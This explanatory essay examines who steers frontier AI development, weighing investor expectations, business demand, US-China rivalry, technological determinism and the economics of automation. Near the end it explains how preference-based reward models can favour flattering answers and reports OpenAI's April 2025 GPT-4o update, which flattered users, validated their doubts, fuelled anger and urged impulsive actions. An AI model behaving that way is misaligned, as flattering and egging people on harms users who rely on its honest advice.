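# Who steers AI development: consumer demand, national competition and humanity's say in its technological future

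## What does it mean to say that AI development is steered?

AI development means designing, training and selling computer systems that do things people otherwise do with their minds, such as writing software or answering questions. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose systems, which can handle many kinds of task. People usually call these systems and their makers *frontier AI*.

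People disagree about what determines the course of AI development. A common answer is consumer demand and competition between states. Companies build what they expect to sell, and states push ahead, or let their companies push ahead, because they fear what a rival state will have. On this view, nobody chooses the overall course, and humanity gets whatever technological future these two pressures produce.

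### The claim as its holders put it

In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (September 2026), Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, calls the powerlessness that AI companies and the government profess "an illusion". According to Rhodes, the heads of AI companies tell the public that only government can slow them down, and the government replies that the market will set the pace. Both add that they could not stop even if they wanted to, because the United States is in a race with China. Rhodes lists measures a government could require tomorrow, including standard safety tests before release and reports of worrying incidents.

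Others hold the view in earnest. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he adds that neither race is regulated in any meaningful sense. Taken literally, that claim is too strong. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, points to the European Union's general AI law and China's experiments with domestic rules, though it also finds that most other states are wary of legislating because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

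The most extreme version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

### Direction, pace and use

To steer AI development is to cause it to take one course rather than another. The course has a direction (which systems companies build), a pace (how fast the systems improve) and a use (where people put them to work). Direction includes whether a company builds a tool that helps an accountant or an agent that replaces one, pace includes whether the agent arrives in 2027 or 2035, and use includes whether tax offices may let it decide cases. One of these can often change without the others. For example, a law could settle whether tax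 offices may let the agent decide cases without changing which systems companies build or how fast they improve.

A force steers AI development if changing it would change what gets built, how soon, or where people use it. Suppose investors stopped believing that businesses would pay for software-writing agents. If AI companies kept training the same agents on the same schedule, expected demand was not steering them, even if their executives often mentioned customers.

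The test is also harder to apply when two forces can substitute for each other. If commercial customers and a defence ministry would each fund a system without the other, removing either one would not stop its development, but removing both would. Varying demand and rivalry one at a time is therefore not enough. Nobody can rerun the last five years with different investors, so the evidence has to come from changes that actually happened and from comparisons between companies or countries.

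Steering in this sense doesn't require intention, so a market can steer without a plan. A person who strongly wants an outcome and gets it hasn't steered if they had no influence on it.

### How a frontier system comes about

A company starts by raising money, and at this point investors decide whether a project of a given size happens. In late May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November its first sale of shares to the public raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

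Most of the money goes to specialised chips and the data centres that house, cool and power them. Companies must order both well before they need them. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the disclosure document the company filed before its share sale. That is more than five times the $141 billion it had raised by then, so most of the money has to come from future sales or future investors. The company is buying chips for demand that it expects but does not yet have. Its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

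Training comes next, in two phases. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and in the first phase a computer adjusts them until the model predicts text well, using an enormous collection of writing and code that engineers have chosen. In the second phase, engineers set the model tasks and reward success, for instance on programming problems with checkable answers or in conversations that people rate. This phase settles much of a system's direction, because a model rewarded for finishing long software jobs alone will turn out differently from one rewarded for explaining things to a student. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's plan is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, competition between companies already affects which training tasks they choose.

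After training and testing a model, the company decides whether and how to release it. It can sell access to everyone or only to selected customers, publish the model's weights for anyone to download, or keep the model to itself. It can also forbid some uses. Rhodes mentions that Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude might have led to biological weapons.

The last step is adoption, when firms, individuals and public bodies decide whether to use the system and for what. Their payments help to fund the next system. Investors had already decided how much money to provide at the start based on their guesses about adoption.

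### The actors in December 2026

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June, now also counts as an AI company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best-known Chinese developers. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is worth more than $5 trillion by Rhodes's account. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes slowing AI development, though the heads of some of the companies he supplies called for a slowdown in September.

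Until 2026, frontier developers that were not part of a larger listed company raised their money privately. In *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to follow SpaceX and Anthropic onto the stock market in 2027. These listings will give a much wider group of shareholders a stake in continued growth. The customers range from individual monthly subscribers to large firms and government ministries.

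The US federal government funds, buys and protects AI, and has done little to restrain it. Ferguson writes that it has resisted individual states' attempts to regulate and passed the responsibility to Congress. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted no regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says Washington is years away from consensus on the security risks and finds no concrete international agreements. China's government regulates its companies and promotes them. Rhodes describes its effort as centred on robotics and industrial efficiency. If that is right, the two countries are pursuing somewhat different goals.

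*Silicon Sovereigns* suggests that the divide between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West. Researchers at publicly funded universities began the work behind systems like ChatGPT, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

### Technological determinism

The dispute over what drives technology is older than AI. *Technological determinism* is the idea that technology develops by its own internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. The opposing idea is that social and economic forces shape technology, so explaining a machine means looking for the people and interests behind it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner called determinism naive, but he also complained that its opponents end up treating the technical things themselves as if they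 did not matter.

Winner's best-known example is the set of some two hundred overpasses across the parkways of Long Island, outside New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the official Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built low on purpose. Twelve-foot buses could not pass under them, so poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, had less chance of reaching the public park at Jones Beach. In his account, the bridges kept Moses's prejudice in effect long after Moses had lost power.

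The sociologist Bernward Joerges thinks the story is wrong. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) reports that American parkways generally barred buses and trucks, whatever the height of their bridges. Ordinary roads and a railway also served Long Island, and raising the overpasses would have been very expensive. The evidence that Moses meant the bridges to exclude anyone consists of two conversations in Caro's book, one of them with a planner who spoke almost half a century after the event.

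The test for steering shows fairly clearly that the rule mattered, rather than Moses's prejudice or the height of the bridges. Without his prejudice, the bridges would still have been low, if Joerges has his facts right. Higher bridges would not have let the buses in, because the rule would still have kept them off. Politics could change the rule, though. Joerges mentions one parkway, from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus operators won access after a long fight.

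Another of Winner's cases survives this sort of objection because it does not depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Nobody planned this, but public research had for decades tended to favour large agricultural businesses, and the machine followed the pattern. Winner does not show that a different research programme would have produced a good machine for small farms, as the test would require.

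He also distinguished the decision whether to have a technology at all from later decisions about its design. He argued that people have the most choice when a technology is new, before equipment, investment and habit fix their early decisions in place. Frontier AI seems to be some way into that process, with hundreds of billions in computing contracts.

Barnett and colleagues defend something close to the determinism that Winner called naive. They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions and appear soon after the prerequisites exist, often in two places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Societies that had not yet met, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, developed irrigation, currency and street grids. Barnett and colleagues also argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it gives a quick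 and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can supply, as nuclear weapons did. They conclude that somebody will build AI that can do any job, because it would give such an advantage.

The examples show that individual inventors are rarely indispensable, but we can learn less from them about which prerequisites a society pays for. Barnett and colleagues note that enough computing power for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, became available only around 2020, but it became available because companies decided to make and buy the chips. Convergence over ten thousand years is also weak evidence about a single decade. The essay sets aside nuclear power because substitutes existed, and human cloning because any advantage would take too long to arrive. With exceptions this broad, hardly any case of restraint could count against its argument.

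The paper also concedes more than its title suggests, allowing that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Its determinism is therefore mainly about the direction of technology, and leaves much of the pace and use open. A thirty-year delay would matter to people alive today.

Critics replied quickly. Drago's *Technocalvinism* argued that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others, and that talk of inevitability gives an excuse to those who want to go faster. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objected that the determinist argument treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. Neither shows that anyone will steer AI in practice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more sympathetic to determinism, arguing that it rightly takes physical and energy limits seriously but overlooks the institutions and interests that work within them.

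Belief in inevitability may itself influence AI development. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds this belief among groups and people who agree on little else: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will escape human control; the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects prosperity from free markets; and the DAIR institute, which expects AI to entrench inequality unless there is a radical change of course. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. A vice president of Nvidia told the senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". The study concludes that belief in inevitability shaped how senators saw their own role, though Blumenthal may have held this view before any executive spoke. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*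 (2025) describes how politicians and executives similarly invoke the arms race with China to resist regulation at home. If so, the race could affect the law even if it had little effect on the engineering.

### The four claims

The view that Rhodes attacks and Ferguson largely shares breaks down into four claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. **Expected demand steers AI development.** Companies and investors choose what to build by what they think customers will pay for. This is false if much the same systems would appear under quite different expectations.
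2. **Rivalry between states steers it.** The American and Chinese governments' fear of falling behind changes what gets built, how fast, or for whom. This is false if officials mostly cite the race to justify what companies would have done anyway.
3. **Together, demand and rivalry leave little choice.** This does not follow from the first two claims, since a force can steer and still leave plenty of room. Companies or governments that took a markedly different course and stayed in the contest would count against it.
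4. **So humanity does not decide its technological future.** This needs a further premise, that what buyers and governments choose is not humanity's own choice. Someone could accept everything above and still answer that buying and voting are how billions of people decide things.

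## How does expected demand decide which AI systems get built?

*Expected demand* is what a company and its investors believe customers will pay for, before the customers have chosen. It affects AI development through money and computing power. Investors fund a company if they like its revenue forecast, and most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Managers then divide the computing power between training new models and running existing ones for customers, and within training they choose which tasks to reward the model for. Using chips to teach a model to repair software leaves less computing power for teaching it to recognise crop diseases.

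Sales then change the forecast of demand. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and repairs software, to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026 its sales were running at more than $2.5 billion a year, as Anthropic (2026) reported when it announced a $30 billion fundraising. The number of customers spending over $1 million a year with the company had grown from a dozen two years earlier to more than 500. By the autumn there were nearly 2,000, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May.

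A price that high commits a company to fast growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) calculated that $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030, up from $4.6 billion in 2025. Managers who have to multiply revenue by at least 75 in five years have little reason to use scarce chips on a product with a small market, however useful it might be.

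### Directed technical change

The standard economic theory of this process is *directed technical change*, on which research goes where inventors expect the largest private return. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, set out a model in which inventors develop machines and sell them at a profit. Each machine works with only one kind of worker (or one kind of land, or energy). With two groups of workers, 1 and 2, the value of inventing a machine for group 1, relative to one for group 2, is

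> V₁ / V₂ = (p₁ / p₂)^(1/β) × (L₁ / L₂)

Here p is the price of what a group produces, L is the number of workers in that group, and β, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much labour contributes to production compared with machines.

The first term is the *price effect*. A machine that helps make expensive goods earns more, so inventors favour scarce goods. The second is the *market size effect*. A machine that more people can use sells more copies, so inventors also favour large groups. Suppose that a unit of software sells for twice as much as a unit of home care, that there are a third as many programmers as carers, and that β is one half. The price effect is then 2², or 4, and the market size effect is one third. Multiplying them shows that inventing for programmers pays 4/3 as much as inventing for carers, so inventors choose programmers even though there are three times as many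 carers.

The two effects work in opposite directions, because a larger group produces more, which lowers the price of what it makes. Which is larger depends on how easily one group's work can replace the other's, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Once prices have adjusted, and with existing technology held fixed, the reward for inventing for group 1 relative to group 2 varies with (L₁ / L₂)^((σ−1)/σ). If σ is 2, doubling the size of group 1 raises this relative reward by about 41%. If σ is one half, doubling the group halves it. Acemoglu used this to explain why the pay of American university graduates later rose relative to everyone else's, even though their number had risen steeply from the 1970s. More graduates meant a bigger market for technology that graduates use.

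### What the company can keep

The formula covers only what inventors can sell. Much of an invention's value goes to people who never pay for it, and this share varies greatly between projects.

In an invented example, a company can build one of two systems, each at a cost of 20. The first drafts contracts for law firms. It is worth 100 to society, and the company captures 40% of that, or 40, in fees. The second finds cheap treatments for a disease of poor countries. It is worth 300, but the patients have little money and other laboratories can copy the results, so the company captures only 5%, or 15. The company would gain 20 on the first system and lose 5 on the second, so it builds the first, and society gets a net benefit of 80 instead of 280.

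The company would prefer the treatments only if it captured more than 13% of their value. If higher demand made both systems twice as valuable, the treatments would bring in 30 and cover their cost, but the contracts would bring in 80 and still get priority for chips.

Companies do start some projects of the second sort. Anthropic runs a life-sciences laboratory and is testing a workbench for scientists, though it has disclosed no commercially significant revenue from research, according to Sacra's business profile *Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the law under which the company is incorporated also requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this duty affects the company's allocation of computing power.

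The calculation can leave out costs in the same way as benefits. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But investors set the share price, and harm to somebody who is neither a customer nor a shareholder lowers it only if a court, a regulator or public anger is likely to make the company pay.

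### Evidence from medicines

A good new drug creates its own market, so finding more research where markets are large does not show that expected markets redirect research. The research could have come first. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* by using the ageing of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. Drug companies could predict these changes but did not cause them.

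They estimated the potential market for each category of drug from the size and income of the age groups that use it. They then compared changes in these markets between 1970 and 2000 with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved. When the potential market for a category grew by 1%, the number of new drugs in it rose by roughly 4% to 6%. The effect held for non-generic drugs and for drugs built on new molecules.

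The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois et al., 2015) used sales across many countries and found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new molecules. That still meets the test for steering, because the expected market changed for reasons unrelated to what companies were developing, and what they developed changed with it. Medicines are a favourable case, though. A patent protects a new molecule for years, and a company can predict the number of sixty-year-olds fairly well. An AI company can't protect its product in the same way or predict its market as well.

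### Need is not enough

David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg attacked this kind of explanation in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). They reviewed well-known studies that had concluded that demand drives invention more than science does, and found that most had confused demand with need. In economics, demand is the quantity people would buy at a given price. Human needs are unlimited, and one can find in hindsight a need that almost any successful invention met. People needed a cure for tuberculosis for thousands of years, but that need doesn't explain why the cure arrived in the 1940s or why other, equally pressing needs went unmet.

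They held that an invention requires both a market and the knowledge to make it at a bearable cost. Acemoglu's model allows for this, since its inventors weigh the reward for each kind of machine against how hard it is to invent. The objection applies more strongly to the looser claim that AI gives people what they want. At any time since the 1960s, businesses would have paid a lot for a machine that writes software, but they got one only when cheap computing and a new kind of model made it possible.

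Coding agents are the best example of expected demand shaping AI development, but they also show how hard it is to separate demand from competition between companies. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, calls coding the first big general use that companies pay heavily for, and puts technology companies' spending with Anthropic at $3 billion to $4 billion a month. Anthropic first launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with one coding agent in April and another in May. That is too soon for OpenAI to have started from nothing in response, so both companies had probably expected the same market.

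But coding is also where the training method works best, because a computer can run the program and check whether it works. The companies want coding agents for their own work too. Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI, which Mowshowitz found at the centre of its filing, needs a model that programs well whether or not any customer buys it. If outside demand for coding had been half as large, the companies would very likely have built coding agents anyway, but they could not have afforded to do so on this scale. Demand therefore seems to explain how fast coding agents were developed better than why the companies chose to build them.

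### Who pays

Anthropic's accounts now give the clearest view of any frontier developer's customers. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year and together supplied 74% of revenue, according to Sacra's summary of the amended filing. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. Many of those are small firms, so private individuals account for at most a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers also account for about a quarter.

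OpenAI relies more on consumers than Anthropic does. More than a billion people used ChatGPT each week in August 2026. In October 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that consumer subscriptions brought in about three quarters of its revenue, though this was before coding agents and the share has probably fallen. At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic together were selling at a rate of about $30 billion a year, by Evans's figures. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's share at about $9 billion, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic's rate had passed $65 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and credits the lead largely to its early attention to business customers.

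Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI has begun to test advertisements in its free and cheapest versions, and when advertising funds a service, the customer is the advertiser. Anthropic used a Super Bowl advertisement to promise that Claude would carry no ads. Google's AI revenue is the hardest of the three to break down. More than a billion people a month use its Gemini app, but Google can also build Gemini into its search engine, office software and Android phones. Google earns advertising revenue when a better AI answer keeps somebody using its search engine, and subscription revenue when it keeps a firm on its office software.

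These figures show almost nothing about government demand. Anthropic's filing divides revenue by how customers pay, with 79% from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions, so a ministry that pays for usage counts in the same total as a bank. The filing does identify revenue from customers who were breaking the company's rules, which made up between 5% and 7% of the total. Some outside experts think many of these customers were querying Claude in bulk to train their own models.

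### Spending ahead of the customers

Companies have committed far more money than customers have promised them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and Alphabet up to $205 billion, according to Fortune's figures from the same month. Together with Microsoft and Meta, they plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

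Some of this spending already has customers, but many of them are AI companies still waiting for customers of their own. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. It has also agreed to five-year leases of Google's chips worth about $161 billion, by Parekh's account. In November, Anthropic reported total commitments of $895.4 billion in an amended filing, with about half due before 2031. That total was about 65 times the $13.8 billion in future purchases that its customers had signed contracts for.

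Most of Anthropic's customers pay as they go, so this comparison makes its position look worse than it is. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. The gamble has worked so far, but it is still a gamble because much of the bill is fixed. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value, even if it did not use the capacity. Revenue growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

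Once a company signs commitments of this kind, it is under pressure to meet its forecast. It can no longer build for whatever market it likes, because it has to find customers who will pay enough to cover the bill. Investors may add conflicting pressures. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that public shareholders would make Anthropic favour lower running costs over greater capability in the near term, which is hard to reconcile with a business plan that depends on ever more capable models.

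### A market of $30 trillion

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its *total addressable market*, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, exceeded $30 trillion. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* compares both figures with the $2.4 trillion that all listed American technology companies earned in the previous year.

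According to the *Journal*, Anthropic based its $30 trillion figure on all the work that AI models could do. Current business spending on software, about $1.5 trillion a year outside China, is too small to account for it. Alex Brunicki, an investor who spoke to Nolan, reasoned that if Claude does a job from end to end, the market for Claude is the labour market for that job. The world's output is worth about $120 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to people as pay, so $30 trillion is about half of what everyone on earth earns by working.

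Nobody has to believe the number. One newsletter writer called it nonsense, and Brunicki expects professional investors to treat it as a mission statement and build their own forecasts. The revenue that PitchBook thought necessary for 2030 is between 1% and 1.5% of that number. Even so, $450 billion would be nearly a third of what businesses outside China spend on software, and one company is unlikely to win that much without taking money from other budgets, the largest of which is usually payroll.

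Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. ION Analytics, a financial news service, observed that this prediction was framed as a warning but also worked as a "terrific sales pitch". Amodei may be sincere, but an investor who believes him has a reason to buy Anthropic's shares as well as to worry about society.

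None of this shows that Anthropic will sell replacements for people rather than tools for them. Employers will also pay for tools that make each employee more productive, and the value of that extra output has no obvious limit. But Anthropic is moving from supplying other firms' products towards doing the work itself. According to Sacra, Spellbook, a contract-review firm that had been buying Anthropic's models, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal.

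### Is it consumer demand?

The term "consumer demand" doesn't fit most of frontier AI. Businesses supply about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and probably more. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in the company, rent it computers and compete with it. The largest decisions, about how many chips to buy and what to use them for, come before the sales and depend on the beliefs of investors and a few managers.

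Consumers matter more at OpenAI and Google, and they matter indirectly at every AI company, since a bank buys Claude to serve its own customers. But a bank that uses AI to cut its costs is acting on its shareholders' wishes at least as much as its depositors'. AI companies are better described as steered by investors' expectations of what employers will pay for. This matters to the argument about humanity's choice, because far fewer people influence those expectations than own a phone.

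### Do markets favour AI that replaces workers?

Employers can save money with AI by getting more from each worker or by replacing workers. Several economists think that markets encourage too much replacement.

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation takes tasks away from people, and that wages have held up in the past because other inventions created new tasks for them. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987 while new tasks raised it by about as much, and that over the next thirty years automation reduced it by about 0.7% a year while new tasks offset about half of that. They worry most about *so-so* technologies, such as self-service checkouts, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but bring little gain in productivity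 to make up for the lost jobs.

A firm can profit from automation that leaves society poorer. Suppose a bank pays a clerk $30 an hour, a machine could do the work for $25, and the clerk's next best job would produce $20 worth of goods an hour. Switching to the machine saves the bank $5 an hour but costs the clerk $10, so society is $5 worse off. This can happen whenever a job pays more than the worker could produce elsewhere, as is often the case where there are unions or profitable firms share their profits with staff. Taxes that fall more heavily on wages than on machines also encourage such automation.

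Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) puts some of the blame on researchers' ambitions. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if its conversation could pass for a human's, and engineers have treated imitation as the goal ever since. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value in technology has come from doing things no human could do before. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, he suggests, they would have had free pottery and plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. The trap is that workers who are no longer needed lose the bargaining power to ask for something different.

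Acemoglu tried to measure the problem in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) by combining estimates of how strongly research responds to profit with rough figures for the harms and benefits that prices leave out. He concluded that the market could be substantially misdirecting research in industrial automation, health care and energy. He rightly calls the evidence suggestive, because the result depends on how much harm one attributes to a lost job, which nobody has measured well.

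The way AI companies now charge removes their commercial reason to keep their customers' staff in their jobs. Software firms used to sell by the seat, so a customer that dismissed half its staff bought half as many licences. Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from usage, so it earns more as customers hand over more and longer tasks, even if the number of people using Claude stays the same. If a customer replaces ten clerks with an agent, Anthropic loses ten cheap subscriptions but collects a large bill for usage.

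Evidence on employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. The fall was concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than assist with it. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies cover a period before coding agents became a large business, so neither is much of a guide to 2026. Job losses alone would also not show that the market had chosen badly, since useful inventions destroy jobs too.

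Critics have also challenged the distinction between replacing people and helping them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can open a job to many others. Satellite navigation replaced the street knowledge that London's taxi drivers spent years memorising, which allowed millions of people without that knowledge to drive for a living. Markets have also produced helpful tools without intervention. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond reported in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that when a software company gave about 5,000 customer-service agents an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced agents gained most.

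The taxi drivers are an awkward example for the critics, because the established drivers did lose. But the general point is strong for systems like Claude, where the same model can advise a lawyer or draft the whole contract. The law firm largely determines whether the model assists lawyers or replaces them when it decides how to use it and whom to employ. The developer still has some influence through what it trains the model to do unaided and how it charges.

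Barnett and colleagues think the automation of all work is inevitable. They expect any preference for helpful tools to be temporary, because a system that needs no human partner will eventually be cheaper than one that does. That argument would be decisive if buyers cared only about cost, but some patients and parents will keep paying for a person. Few buyers of contract review are likely to do the same.

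## Do sales and usage show what people want?

More than a billion people use AI, most of them by choice. They can delete the app or try a rival's in a minute. A defender of the market can say that people have already decided, because they tried AI and kept using it, and companies built more of what they used.

The general form of this argument is *consumer sovereignty*, the view that consumers, through their purchases, decide what an economy produces. William Hutt, an economist at the University of Cape Town, coined the term and defined it in a 1936 book. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt compared buying goods to voting and thought competition made employers the servants of the public. He meant consumer sovereignty as an ideal for judging economies and didn't claim that any real economy fully met it.

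Companies that misread their customers lose money, so they have reason to find out what people like. Markets also have an advantage over surveys when a product is new. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Meaning of Competition* (1946), described competition as a process that forms opinions, because people learn what is best and cheapest only as rival sellers try things. In 2021 hardly anyone could have said whether they wanted a chatbot, or what for, but many people have now tried several.

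Sales show what people will pay for, but most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The billion users also include people who had little choice. Employees use whichever system their employer has bought, and Google shows AI answers above its search results to people who never asked for them.

### Do companies create the wants they satisfy?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a more basic objection in his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*. If companies create the wants that their products satisfy, then satisfying those wants is a poor reason for making the products. In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, he compared economists who ignore this to a benefactor who keeps raising money for hospital beds while the town doctor fills them by running over pedestrians. Wants can depend on production because people want what they see their neighbours have, or because producers create the want through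 advertising and salesmanship.

Galbraith went further in *The New Industrial State* (1967). He thought that large firms reversed the textbook order, in which consumers have preferences and firms respond to them. In his view, complex products need years of planning, so large firms first decide what they can and want to make, then use advertising and consumer credit to make sure it sells. His son James, in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*, gives the example of Boeing, which would not have built the 787 airliner if it had doubted it could sell the plane.

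Hayek replied to Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* in a 1961 article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, counting only food, shelter and sex as innate, but argued that this does not make learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, yet Hayek's taste for Jane Austen was still his own. He also denied that any particular producer can determine what people want, because each producer's efforts are only one influence among many and consumers still choose between rival offers. He conceded that if a producer could do so, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

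Hayek is right about how people came to want chatbots. A student who hears about ChatGPT from a friend and uses it to understand calculus has a want as real as any other. Galbraith's account of large firms better fits the order of events, since AI companies order chips and train models years before they know what customers will pay for. But early investment does not guarantee sales, and AI companies have launched many products that few people used.

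Hayek's concession matters more for AI than it did for the goods of 1961. A soap maker could try to influence buyers with a thirty-second advertisement, but not through the soap itself. A chatbot talks to its users every day, sometimes about their most private concerns, and its maker can change how it talks to all of them within days. Users can still leave, so the maker falls well short of determining what they want, but it has a kind of influence that Hayek assumed no producer had.

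### How ratings enter a model

Companies also build measured preference directly into their models. In the most common method, engineers show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They collect many thousands of these choices and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater will prefer A to B:

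> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. If they actually choose A 90% of the time, fitting the model widens the difference to about 2.2, where the formula predicts 90%.

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Companies usually limit how much this training can change the chatbot from its original version, because it will otherwise learn to give odd answers that score well but don't help anyone.

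The formula leaves out much of what people want. It uses only the difference between two scores, so a rater who finds both answers poor still counts in favour of one of them. It also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of raters slightly prefer a flattering answer and 40% strongly dislike it, the fitted gap is about 0.4 in favour of flattery, and training towards higher reward pushes the chatbot to flatter everybody, including the 40%. Raters also judge an answer before they have acted on its advice.

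### The GPT-4o update

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed these problems publicly. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that tried too hard to please users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

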